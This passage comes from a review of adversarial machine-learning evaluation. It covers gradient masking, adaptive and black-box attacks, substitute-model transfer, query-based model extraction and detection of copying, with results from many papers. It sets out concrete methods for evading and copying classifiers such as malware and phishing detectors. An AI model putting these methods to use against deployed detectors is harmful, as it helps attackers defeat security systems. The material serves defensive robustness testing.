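This doesn't contradict the rule that more knowledge never hurts, since that rule is about the best possible attacks. Let $M$ be the success rate that a tester measures and $R$ the highest rate that the same kind of attacker could achieve. Then

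$$M_{\text{informed}} \le R_{\text{informed}}, \qquad M_{\text{outsider}} \le R_{\text{outsider}} \le R_{\text{informed}}$$

No inequality here puts $M_{\text{informed}}$ above $R_{\text{outsider}}$, or even above $M_{\text{outsider}}$. In the example with 1,000 inputs, a white-box test that broke 200 would report a risk of 0.2, although an outsider could reach 0.6. The formulas do give

$$R_{\text{informed}} \ge \max(M_{\text{informed}},\, M_{\text{outsider}})$$

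so any success by an outsider also counts against a white-box claim. For thermometer encoding, the designers' own figures had already shown that white-box accuracy could be no higher than 67%.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking: a black-box attack beats a white-box one, a single-step attack beats a many-step one, random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks fail, larger changes to the input don't help the attacker, and an attack allowed unlimited changes doesn't always succeed. An attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a ship, so any failure in that case must come from the attack. Athalye and colleagues caution that some cases of masking may show none of these signs.

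In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine defences that their designers had mostly evaluated with white-box attacks. The black-box attacker had some or all of the original training images, trained a substitute model on the defended classifier's outputs for them, and used six standard attacks on the substitute to make adversarial examples. The researchers measured how much more accurate each defence was under attack than an undefended classifier.

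Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points, even though the attacker never saw their weights. On small colour photographs, the exceptions were the best version of Buffer Zones, which gained up to 66.7 points, and The Odds are Odd, which gained 31.9. On pictures of clothing, they were Buffer Zones and a defence that applies a series of random transformations. But Buffer Zones lost 17 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the random transformations lost 15 on ordinary pictures of clothing.

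Mahmood and colleagues left out attackers who work by queries alone, because even a little randomness in a classifier can stop them. The researchers therefore measured gains only against attackers who use substitute models, and a defence that did well might still fail against other outsiders. They recommend testing future defences with both kinds of attacker.

### When the attack is adaptive and still too weak

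By 2020, most designers had learned to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all had come with an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen using existing techniques. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results.

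Some of the original attacks had stopped too soon. One defence trains several models to disagree with one another, and its designers had measured 48% accuracy against attacks of ten small steps. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened this attack without giving the attacker any more knowledge. Accuracy fell to 26% when they tripled the step size, to 10% when they also increased the number of steps to 250, and to 7% when they also made three attempts per image. A newer attack on the remaining images reduced it to zero.

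Other defences took more thought to break. A defence called k-Winners Take All keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so its output jumps as the image changes. The researchers smoothed the jumps by averaging over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image, and accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%. The Odds are Odd adds random noise to an image and checks how its scores change. Ordinary attacks produce images that are either too sensitive to noise or not sensitive enough. The researchers instead made images whose scores matched those of a normal image from another class, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

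Four of the thirteen defences also appear in *Beware the Black-Box*, so their results can be roughly compared on colour photographs. k-Winners Take All, the models trained to disagree and a defence based on error-correcting codes all did very badly against white-box attackers, and gave little or no protection against an outsider with the full training data. The Odds are Odd failed completely against a white-box attacker but gained those 31.9 points against the outsider. One reason is that it rejects suspicious inputs without labelling them, which leaves the outsider less data for training a substitute. On the pictures of clothing, its average gain was only 2.3 points. A defence can therefore fail a white-box test and still hinder outsiders, though only one of these four hindered them much.

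Tramèr and colleagues offer an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They conclude that no automatic tool will ever be enough. AutoAttack, the usual suite of ready-made attacks, had been run on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks defeated completely.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, then built models that AutoAttack misjudges by a wide margin. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained this front end very briefly, with tiny adjustments. It barely changed the images but masked the gradients, even though nothing in its design would normally do so. They also tried choosing at random among three models for every query. For one type of network on small colour photographs,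 accuracy was as follows:

| Classifier | Basic gradient attack | Gradient-free search | Attack that skips the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 0% | 1% | Not applicable |
| One model with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three ordinary models | 2% | 76% | Not applicable |
| Random choice of three models with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops only the gradient attack, and the random choice of model stops only the gradient-free search. The search compares scores from successive queries, which may differ because the model changed rather than the image. Together the two defenses stop both attacks, but the front end barely changes images, so an attacker who knows about it can ignore it and compute the gradient for the classifier behind it.

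The most extreme result came from a system that picks one of three models at random, where the models' main classifiers had also had some adversarial training. Its accuracy on 500 images was 90.8% under a version of AutoAttack adapted to random models, but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. At the time, the best model on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, had about 71%. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one privately. Boytsov and colleagues had done so without realising that it could fail, and they describe AutoAttack's warning about randomness as easy to miss.

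This case also shows how the usual check for masking can fail. Accuracy was 92.4% under the gradient attacks, and adding gradient-free search lowered it only to 90.8%. A tester who saw such a small difference might have concluded that the gradients were not masked.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Masking still occurs, sometimes in classifiers with no added defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard white-box attacks failed on three of the six types of model, even with no limit on how much they could change the image, because numerical error made the computed gradients zero. The attacks worked once the researchers based them on the difference between the model's raw scores for "marked" and "blank". They knew of no earlier case of masking without a defence. An election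 office that relied on the standard attacks could unknowingly have bought a vulnerable scanner. Federal guidelines also ask vendors to publish how their scanners classify marks.

Defences that use diffusion models have been harder to judge. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and the defence adds noise to a suspicious image, then uses the model to clean it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says that the designers of a well-known version reported 70.64% accuracy using estimated gradients. Two later groups questioned this result. The first computed the gradients in full and reported 46.84%, and the second reported 45.83%.

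Full gradients can take too much computation, because the cleaning may run for several hundred steps. Where *NADD* (2026) can't compute them, it uses an estimate that needs less computation, although earlier work had found that this estimate can overstate accuracy. Another shortcut is to compute gradients as though the defence left the image unchanged, as in the attack on Boytsov and colleagues' front end. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works well against blurring and JPEG compression but much less well against diffusion, which noticeably alters even clean images. A tester who uses the shortcut against diffusion may therefore overestimate the defence because the gradients are inaccurate.

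Careful testing can also support a defence's good score. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defences that compress an image and reconstruct it. One, called Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks, which is the classic pattern of gradient masking. Another lost only a little accuracy across a range of adaptive attacks, and the attack using its true gradients was usually the strongest or close to it. Even so, when the attacker could make larger changes to the image, approximate gradients sometimes worked better than the true ones, so some masking may remain.

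Testers still routinely compare white-box results with black-box attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that gradient-free search did worse against its defence than every white-box attack, as it should if the gradients are sound. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran SPSA alongside white-box attacks on classifiers that classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. Finding no sign of masking is some evidence that a robustness score is accurate, but the evidence is weaker when the defence also interferes with gradient-free search. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence designed to interfere with such search by shaping what an attacker can learn from the classifier's output scores. The defence uses no randomness,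 so a tester can't rely on noisy outputs to detect it.

*Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, lists the detection of masking as an open problem, with no single method that covers fixed models, randomised models and AI agents.

Adversarial training has lasted much better than the defences that failed in 2018. The robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) keep between 27% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack on small colour photographs, with the same limit on changes to the image as in the 2018 tests. They also make more mistakes on ordinary images, where their accuracy is 82% to 94%. These scores are lower than many that later collapsed, but they are more believable, partly because many people have attacked this kind of model without breaking it.

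### What the weights add

With the weights, a tester can compute gradients instead of estimating them from thousands of queries, and can run every black-box attack as well. Access to the whole system also helps the tester find out why an attack fails. One of the thirteen defences in Tramèr and colleagues' study combined four measures of how well an image fitted each class. Its designers had attacked all four together and failed. By inspecting the model, which an outsider could not have done, the researchers found that only one measure had much influence. They targeted that measure, adjusted the attack to avoid the defence's detector, and reduced accuracy to 1%.

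If a white-box attack fails, missing information is not the reason. But the failure may still come from a bad gradient, too few steps or a badly chosen objective, and only a proof can rule these out. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025, later research had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples to be ineffective. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in defences for language models.

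A test's reliability therefore depends on the work that goes into the attack, and until recently an expert had to do that work. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents can do it instead. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, broke 75% of 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. The best agent on the original code broke 21%. Models are much better now, so these figures probably understate what agents can currently do. If agents become reliable at this, a company that retrains its detector every week could run a new adaptive attack on every version.

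## How close can an outsider's substitute model come to the target?

An attack through a substitute model works only if its adversarial examples transfer, meaning they also fool the target. Many black-box tests rely on transfer, and their results depend heavily on which substitute the tester gives the attacker.

### From an undefended model to a perfect copy

Testers have used substitutes of very different quality:

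| Substitute | What the attacker needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The target without its defence | The original classifier | It takes no account of the defence |
| A model trained the same way on other data | The design, and similar data | It may learn different weaknesses |
| A model trained on the target's answers | Queries, and a few realistic inputs | The owner may limit or notice the queries |
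| A perfect copy | The weights, through a leak, publication or exact extraction | Only random values that the target draws afresh |

The denoiser that later fell to 0% accuracy had looked strong because its designers used the weakest of these.

Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker who trains a substitute on their own data depends partly on luck. Training it on the target's answers instead lets the attacker improve it with more work. An attacker who can't query the target can still improve the odds by crafting inputs that fool several substitutes at once. In a 2016 experiment that Goodfellow cites, images made to fool four classifiers reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which the attack hadn't used, to at most 6%.

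A perfect copy gives the same answer as the target for every input, so any example that fools the copy also fools the target. A test that gives an outsider a perfect copy is therefore a white-box test. Such a test was appropriate for Gmail's file-type model, because Google had published the weights. But anyone who dismisses black-box tests because outsiders can always copy a model is making a factual claim, and the evidence for it varies by type of model.

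### An example with two features

Suppose a detector measures two features of a file, $a$ and $b$, and flags the file when $2a + b - 2$ is positive. The attacker's file has $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, so it scores 1 and the detector flags it. The attacker may move each feature up or down by at most 0.5, and uses a substitute to decide which way:

| Substitute's weights for $a$ and $b$ | Altered file | Target's score | Result |
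|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (perfect copy) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | Evades |
| 2 and −1 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | Caught |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | Evades |

A tester who tried only the substitute with weights 2 and −1 would report that the detector had withstood the attack, even though a permitted disguise exists. The substitute with weights 1 and 3 has badly wrong relative weights, but it works as well as a perfect copy because, with this limit on changes, the attacker only needs to know which direction to change each feature to lower the score.

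A different limit reverses the result. Suppose the attacker may make a total change of 0.6, divided between the features in any way. With a perfect copy, the attacker applies the whole change to $a$, which gives (0.4, 1) and a score of −0.2. The substitute with weights 2 and −1 also has its largest weight on $a$, so it leads to the same change, and the attack now succeeds. With the substitute whose weights are 1 and 3, the attacker applies the whole change to $b$, which gives (1, 0.4) and a score of 0.4, so the attack fails. How close a substitute has to be therefore depends on the limit on the attacker's changes.

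### What predicts transfer

For small changes, a formula separates the target's contribution from the substitute's. Let $w$ be the target's gradient and $v$ the substitute's, with an angle $\theta$ between them. If the attacker makes a change of length $\varepsilon$ directly against $v$, the target's score falls by about

$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|\cos\theta$$

The length of the target's gradient, $\|w\|$, measures how sensitive the target is to any attack. The cosine measures how closely the direction of the substitute's gradient matches the target's, and equals 1 for a perfect copy. In the example, it is 0.6 for the substitute with weights 2 and −1, so an attacker using that substitute needs a change 1.67 times as long as an attacker with a perfect copy would need. An attacker can therefore make up for a poor substitute with larger changes, if the rules allow them.

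Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) tested a wide range of linear and nonlinear classifiers in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and identified two main factors in whether attacks transfer, the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the substitute. They measured the size of the target's gradient, how well it aligns with the substitute's gradient, and how much the substitute's loss varies. A complex substitute's gradients can change sharply from one point to the next, so an attack may exploit a quirk of the substitute that the target doesn't share.

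How often adversarial examples transfer also depends on the type of model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 handwritten digits. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between models using logistic regression, a points system much like the invented malware detector. Goodfellow's lecture illustrates why, with two such models that learned similar weights from different digits. Between neural networks, at least 49% transferred. Transfer across types was uneven. A decision tree, which sorts images by a series of yes-or-no questions, misclassified 87% of the examples made on logistic regression, while a neural network misclassified at most 38% of the examples from any model.

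Attackers who need a particular wrong answer succeed less often. Miller and colleagues trained a substitute for a classifier with 100 classes. The target misclassified more than 80% of the substitute's adversarial examples, but put only 56% in the class the attacker had chosen. This extra difficulty doesn't arise with a malware detector, which can misclassify a harmful file only as harmless.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

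In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner measured how much better substitutes help an attacker. They attacked ten methods for detecting adversarial examples at three levels of knowledge. The first attacker doesn't know there is a detector and attacks the undefended classifier. The second knows the type of detector and how the owner trained it, and trains a substitute on separate data of similar size and quality. The third has the detector's weights.

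One defence trained the classifier to recognise adversarial examples as an extra class. On handwritten digits, the results were:

| What the attacker used | Attacks that succeeded | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| The undefended classifier | Under 2% | 2.05 |
| Their own defended model, trained on other digits | 98% | 5.3 |
| The target's weights | 100% | 2.26 |

A tester who used only the undefended classifier would have thought the defence nearly perfect. An attacker who had never seen the target's weights or training images succeeded almost as often as one with the weights, but needed changes more than twice as large, measured by the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. Hardly any of that increase came from the defence, because the same kind of transfer attack on an undefended target needed changes of 5.1.

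One detector examined the classifier's inner layers. Of the adversarial examples made on one trained version, 84% also fooled another version trained on different data, and this rose to 98% when the changes to the images were 28% larger. Another detector compared each image with the training data. An attacker with only 5% as much data could imitate this detector well enough to evade it, with changes no larger than a fully informed attacker needed.

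The most successful defence switched off random parts of the network, ran each image many times and rejected images that got inconsistent answers. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack. They then looked for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, which worked 98% of the time on digits. Examples made this way on a substitute model succeeded against the target 90% of the time, or 98% with changes 15% larger. Keeping the model secret added little protection because the randomness had already made the white-box attack almost as hard as a transfer attack.

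Carlini and Wagner could evade all ten detectors when they had the weights. Because they used a stronger basic attack, six of the detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them.

These experiments also weaken Miller and colleagues' case for hiding the detector, which rested partly on the lack of evidence that an attacker could imitate it. Examples that evaded one trained detector usually evaded another of the same design. But Carlini and Wagner's attacker knew the design, so Miller and colleagues can still argue that a custom detector with an unknown design is harder to imitate.

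### Training a substitute on the target's answers

An outsider doesn't need a large collection of labelled data if the target will supply the labels. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced a method for doing this and used it on a neural network hosted by the company MetaMind, which misclassified 84.24% of the resulting adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues then extended the method to other types of model. On handwritten digits, it works as follows:

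1. The attacker collects 100 images of digits and asks the target to label them.
2. The attacker trains a first substitute on these labels. It is usually poor.
3. For each image, the attacker uses the substitute's gradient to find the direction in which its answer changes fastest, and takes a small step that way to make a new image.
4. The target labels the new images, and the attacker trains a new substitute on the whole set.
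5. The attacker repeats the last two steps, then makes adversarial examples on the final substitute.

The new images tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, where the target's outputs are most informative. Each round doubles the set, so the attacker has made $100 \cdot 2^{\rho}$ queries after $\rho$ rounds, or 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To reduce the number of queries, Papernot and colleagues also tried adding only 400 images in each round after the third, for a total of 2,000 after six rounds. In that version, they also periodically reversed the direction of the steps, which made the substitutes more accurate.

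They tested the attack on models that Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services had trained for them on digits. The attacker saw only labels. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each target misclassified:

| Queries | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
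| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (improved method) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Once the substitute is ready, the attacker can make any number of adversarial examples without further queries. Papernot and colleagues made 10,000.

The targets were easy, however. Amazon stated in its documentation that its service used logistic regression, and adversarial examples transfer better between logistic regression models than between models of any other single type. Both models got only about 92% of ordinary digits right, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results prove that an outsider can succeed with labels and a few hundred queries, but they are little evidence of how often this would work against a well-defended security classifier. Adding adversarial examples to the Google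 model's training data didn't help. A new substitute fooled the retrained model 94.2% of the time after three rounds and every time after six.

### Copying the answers or the weaknesses

A substitute can agree with the target on most ordinary inputs and still be a poor guide to its weaknesses. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, measured both on a classifier of German traffic signs. They compared Papernot and colleagues' method with two of their own, each using about 110,000 queries:

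| How the attacker made new images | Agreement with the target | Examples that produced the attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' method | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Several gradient steps towards randomly chosen classes | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random changes of colour | 62.5% | 27.5% |

The substitute that agreed with the target most often was the least useful for attacking it. The random-colour method would therefore suit a competitor copying the service, but an attacker trying to evade it would do better with gradient steps. A model's owner can't judge how safe it is from evasion by measuring how faithfully outsiders can copy its answers.

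Training the substitute better also helps the attacker. On digits, with the same number of queries, Juuti and colleagues raised the share of adversarial examples that made the target give any wrong label from 56.2% to 87.7%. A tester who used the older method would have overestimated how much secrecy protected the target, because the substitute was badly trained.

In their experiments, hiding the training settings, such as how long the owner trained the model, gave no protection, because attackers who searched for good settings did as well as or better than attackers who knew the real ones. Hiding the architecture did help. Across five target architectures, transfer from substitutes of a different depth was worse than from the matching architecture in 19 of 20 cases.

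An owner can make attacks harder to transfer, without hiding the model completely, by returning only labels instead of probabilities. With 50 real images of each digit, the attacker fooled the target 65% of the time using probabilities and 48% using labels, which is still a high rate. The substitutes agreed with the target about equally often in both cases.

### Attacking without a substitute

An outsider who receives probabilities can estimate the target's gradient directly, as in the gradient-free attacks that researchers use to check for masking. Bhagoji, He and colleagues, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, found ways to keep the number of queries from growing with the number of pixels. These attacks avoid the uncertainty of transfer, but they must query the target again for every new example. When Juuti and colleagues tried one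 such method, each adversarial example took several thousand queries on digits and several hundred on traffic signs.

Other attacks need only labels, which here means whether the detector flags a file. In the example with two features, the outsider starts from (0, 0), which passes, and tries the point halfway to the blocked file at (1, 1). The file at (0.5, 0.5) also passes, so one query gives them a disguise within the limit. If they want a smaller change to the blocked file, they can keep halving the gap between a file that passes and one that doesn't. After about ten queries, they will know that the verdict changes near (0.667, 0.667). Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters worked in a similar way.

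Images have many more possible directions, and most of the effort goes into choosing among them. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes several label-only methods, including Sign-OPT, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, and RayS, which searches a set of directions without estimating a gradient.

### Recovering the weights exactly

An outsider can copy a linear model exactly by querying it. If the two-feature detector returns its score, the outsider needs three queries. The score at (0, 0) is −2, which is the constant. The score at (1, 0) is 0, so the weight of $a$ is 2, and the score at (0, 1) is −1, so the weight of $b$ is 1. A detector with $n$ features takes $n + 1$ queries. If the detector uses logistic regression and returns a probability $p$, the outsider can recover the score with $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

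Labels are enough to find the boundary. With $b$ at 0, the label changes at $a = 1$, and with $a$ at 0, it changes at $b = 2$. The detector's boundary is the only straight line through both points. The outsider doesn't know the scale of the weights, but the scale doesn't affect any label.

Juuti and colleagues describe a 2016 attack that extracted logistic regression models by solving such equations, and another that recovered decision trees by tracing the paths through them. Neither worked on deep neural networks. The same researchers also had a method for extracting small neural networks. When Juuti and colleagues tried it on a larger digit classifier, the copy agreed with the target on only 6.3% of real digits after 102,400 queries.

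Many neural networks compute functions made of linear pieces, and an attacker can work out the weights by finding the corners where the pieces meet. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov used this method to recover a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters almost exactly, with about three million queries. A 2024 attack recovered the final layer of two OpenAI language models through the company's public interface for under $20. Owners can no longer assume that weights stored on a server are secret from people who can query the model. But an attacker who only wants to evade a classifier rarely needs such a precise copy, as the substitute with weights 1 and 3 showed.

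### When the target is adversarially trained

Most of these transfer attacks succeeded against targets with little or no defence. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 leading black-box attacks on an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the same image classifier, using 5,000 ImageNet images. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. The three best attacks succeeded 81% to 90% of the time on the ordinary version, but none of the 13 succeeded more than 17% of the time on the adversarially trained one.

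Attacks that relied entirely on ordinary substitute models succeeded about 1% to 3% of the time against the adversarially trained version, and the label-only attack SignFlip succeeded about 4% of the time. The most successful black-box attack, Square, succeeded 16% of the time. It changes random squares of the image and uses the target's responses to guide the search. AutoAttack, which used the target's weights, succeeded 44% of the time. A company that tested only transfer from ordinary models would therefore underestimate both the best black-box attack and an attacker who has the weights.

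Some of the apparent safety came from the choice of substitutes. Djilani and colleagues repeated the transfer attacks with adversarially trained substitutes, which anyone can download. One attack, BASES, combines several substitutes and adjusts their influence according to the target's responses. Its success rate against one of the most robust models available rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. The attacker had learned nothing new about the target's weights, so the original figure was low mostly because the substitutes were unsuitable. One of the new substitutes was a smaller model from the target's designers, which probably helped.

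On an undefended target, using robust substitutes cut the same attack's success rate from 81% to 18%. Fenaux and colleagues later found the same pattern. A careful black-box test should include both robust and non-robust substitutes, because a real attacker can try both.

Even with the better substitutes, outsiders succeeded less often against that target than AutoAttack, which succeeded 26% of the time. The gap may be a benefit of keeping the weights secret, or stronger black-box attacks may close it. The benchmark does establish that models that resist white-box attacks usually resist black-box ones too. The main exception was a defence that combined a robust model with an ordinary one. It ranked near the top against AutoAttack but did worse than several lower-ranked models against many black-box attacks, probably because attackers' ordinary substitutes resembled the ordinary model in the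 defence.

### Catching the copier

Owners can also try to detect copying. Juuti and colleagues' detector, PRADA, measures the distance from each new query to the customer's nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class. An honest customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve, but an attacker who makes new images by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount produces many nearly identical distances. Once PRADA has 100 distances, it raises an alarm if their distribution is too far from a bell curve.

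Juuti and colleagues' detector caught Papernot and colleagues' attack on the digit classifier after 120 queries, only 20 queries after the attacker switched from real images to artificial ones. It produced no false alarms at that setting. Attacks on the traffic-sign classifier were harder to detect without false alarms. The setting that avoided them missed one of Juuti and colleagues' own attacks. A stricter setting caught that attack but often flagged customers who sent successive photographs of a sign as a car approached it.

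Following Kerckhoffs's principle, Juuti and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how PRADA works, including its threshold. This attacker can hide by adding harmless queries that restore the bell curve of distances between queries. They estimated that this would take three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself, such as 14,274 on top of 1,600 for one attack on digits. The real number could be higher, because they calculated the distances the attacker would need but did not produce the queries, and several simple ways of producing them failed. But an attacker can also split the queries among enough accounts that none looks suspicious.

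Miller and colleagues use their tamper detector to judge whether a batch of queries looks unlike normal data. In a test on small colour photographs, the area under the ROC curve was above 0.97 for larger batches in the last two rounds of copying, meaning that a randomly chosen attacker's batch looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 97% of the time. They report that the attacker's substitute was still not very good at that stage, so the detector would flag the attack in time.

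A score of 0.97 can still mean many false alarms if copying is rare. If the owner's chosen threshold flags 2% of honest batches, a service that receives 10,000 of them a day will investigate 200 innocent customers daily. Juuti and colleagues also object that detectors that compare queries with the training data may flag honest customers who send a different kind of data. Miller and colleagues' approach has an advantage over PRADA against attackers with many accounts, because it can detect unusual queries whichever account sends them.

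Some owners try to mislead attackers who are copying their classifier. Miller and colleagues describe a defence that adds random noise to a linear classifier's weights, and report that on some data it reduced the success rate of later evasion attacks only from 80% to 65%. The noisy classifier has to remain accurate to be useful, so most of the labels it gives the attacker are still correct.

Neither kind of monitoring has much to detect if the attacker sends only real inputs, a limit that Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged for their own monitor in 2024. Juuti and colleagues trained a substitute using five real photographs of each of the 43 types of traffic sign, 215 queries in all, and its adversarial examples fooled the target 91% of the time. PRADA raised its first alarms on that classifier after 430 queries, when attackers began to send artificial images, so an attacker who stopped at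 215 would probably have looked like an ordinary customer.

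## What real attackers know and how long secrets last

To copy a classifier, an attacker must be allowed to make enough queries and must think the copy is worth the effort. Anyone who tests against a "realistic attacker" has to make assumptions about both. Query access is easier to check, because researchers can ask the classifier's owner.

### What companies say outsiders can do

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box evasion, where outsiders can obtain the model and submit inputs to it. A larger share, 34.6%, described a system open to black-box evasion, where outsiders can submit inputs but can't obtain the model.

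The survey also asked how many queries outsiders could send. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries | Respondents whose systems allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | Not applicable |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
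| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | Not applicable |

The other 19.1% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is too generous to attackers, partly because few companies set their query limit at the number most of the attacks need. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. Of the systems in the table that accept any queries from outsiders, 54% allow more than 1,000, which is enough for 10 of the 11 attacks.

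The respondents described the access their companies grant, and attackers may get more. Almost half also said they fine-tune someone else's model on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and build a substitute from it. The survey covered AI of every kind, and only about one respondent in seven worked in cybersecurity, so the percentages may differ for security classifiers.

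### Attackers who guess

Attackers who have access to a classifier may not use it to compute gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples made with gradients. They then asked a security company for data from a detector it ran for customers to catch phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, experts had to check by hand about 9,000 samples that the detector could not classify with confidence.

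Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small number of the others, the researchers found decades-old tricks, which Eykholt and colleagues summarise as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. A successful gradient attack would make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the page would not appear among the uncertain cases. Incident databases are also limited to attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited their work to say that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

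Simple tricks may also be common because they work. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) examined 6,000 cases in which detectors had failed, and found that simple changes to a page could defeat detectors that rely on recognising logos. Eykholt and colleagues describe two fraudsters who fooled a Chinese facial recognition system in 2018 with lifelike images made from photographs, then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. The fraudsters knew nothing about the model's weights, but the system seems to have let them try as often as they liked.

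In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on what they already knew about phishing.

The number of queries is a poor measure of the resources an attack takes, since the winners saved queries by spending more time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

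Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, in which a post passes through several layers of checks. The early layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final verdict combines several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer gets little useful feedback. They argue that a defence is worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

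That is a strong argument for including simple attacks in every test, but it doesn't show what attackers would do if they stopped working. Phishers may try something harder once misspelling fails, as spammers did when they turned to image spam.

### A detector whose design was public

PDFrate was an online service that scored PDF files for signs of malware. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) used it to measure how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker. PDFrate's designers had published the learning algorithm, its settings and 135 of the 202 features. One of the training sets, with 5,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious files, was also public. Only the other 67 features and the trained models were secret.

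Šrndić and Laskov could alter 68 features, and could only increase about half of those. They started with 100 malicious files, 97 of which PDFrate had scored at 100%. They prepared every disguise on their own computers and submitted only the finished files, with these results:

| What the attacker knew | Median score after the best attack tried |
|---|---|
| Some of the features | About 33% |
| Those features and the type of classifier | 37% |
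| Those features and the training data | 29% |
| All of the above | 28% |

In the second row, extra knowledge seems to hurt the attacker only because Šrndić and Laskov didn't try their stronger attack in that case. With the weaker attack, knowing the type of classifier lowered the median from about 42% to 37%.

Knowing everything in the table instead of just the features lowered the best median by only about five points. Šrndić and Laskov conclude that the features were the most important thing to know, but they never tested an attacker who didn't know the features, because they knew of no method such an attacker could use. Their results show that hiding the training data and the type of classifier would have protected PDFrate very little, but not how much hiding all the features would have helped.

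Having the real training data also helped an attacker predict PDFrate's scores. A substitute classifier trained on other data gave the attacker's files a median score of 18%, but PDFrate gave them 37%. When the substitute was trained on the real data, its median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%. That accuracy matters to an attacker who has only one chance to submit a file.

PDFrate's designers had suggested adding examples of expected attacks to the training data. In Šrndić and Laskov's tests, this worked well against the attack the defender had expected, but accuracy fell below 10% against a different one.

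### Models on users' own devices

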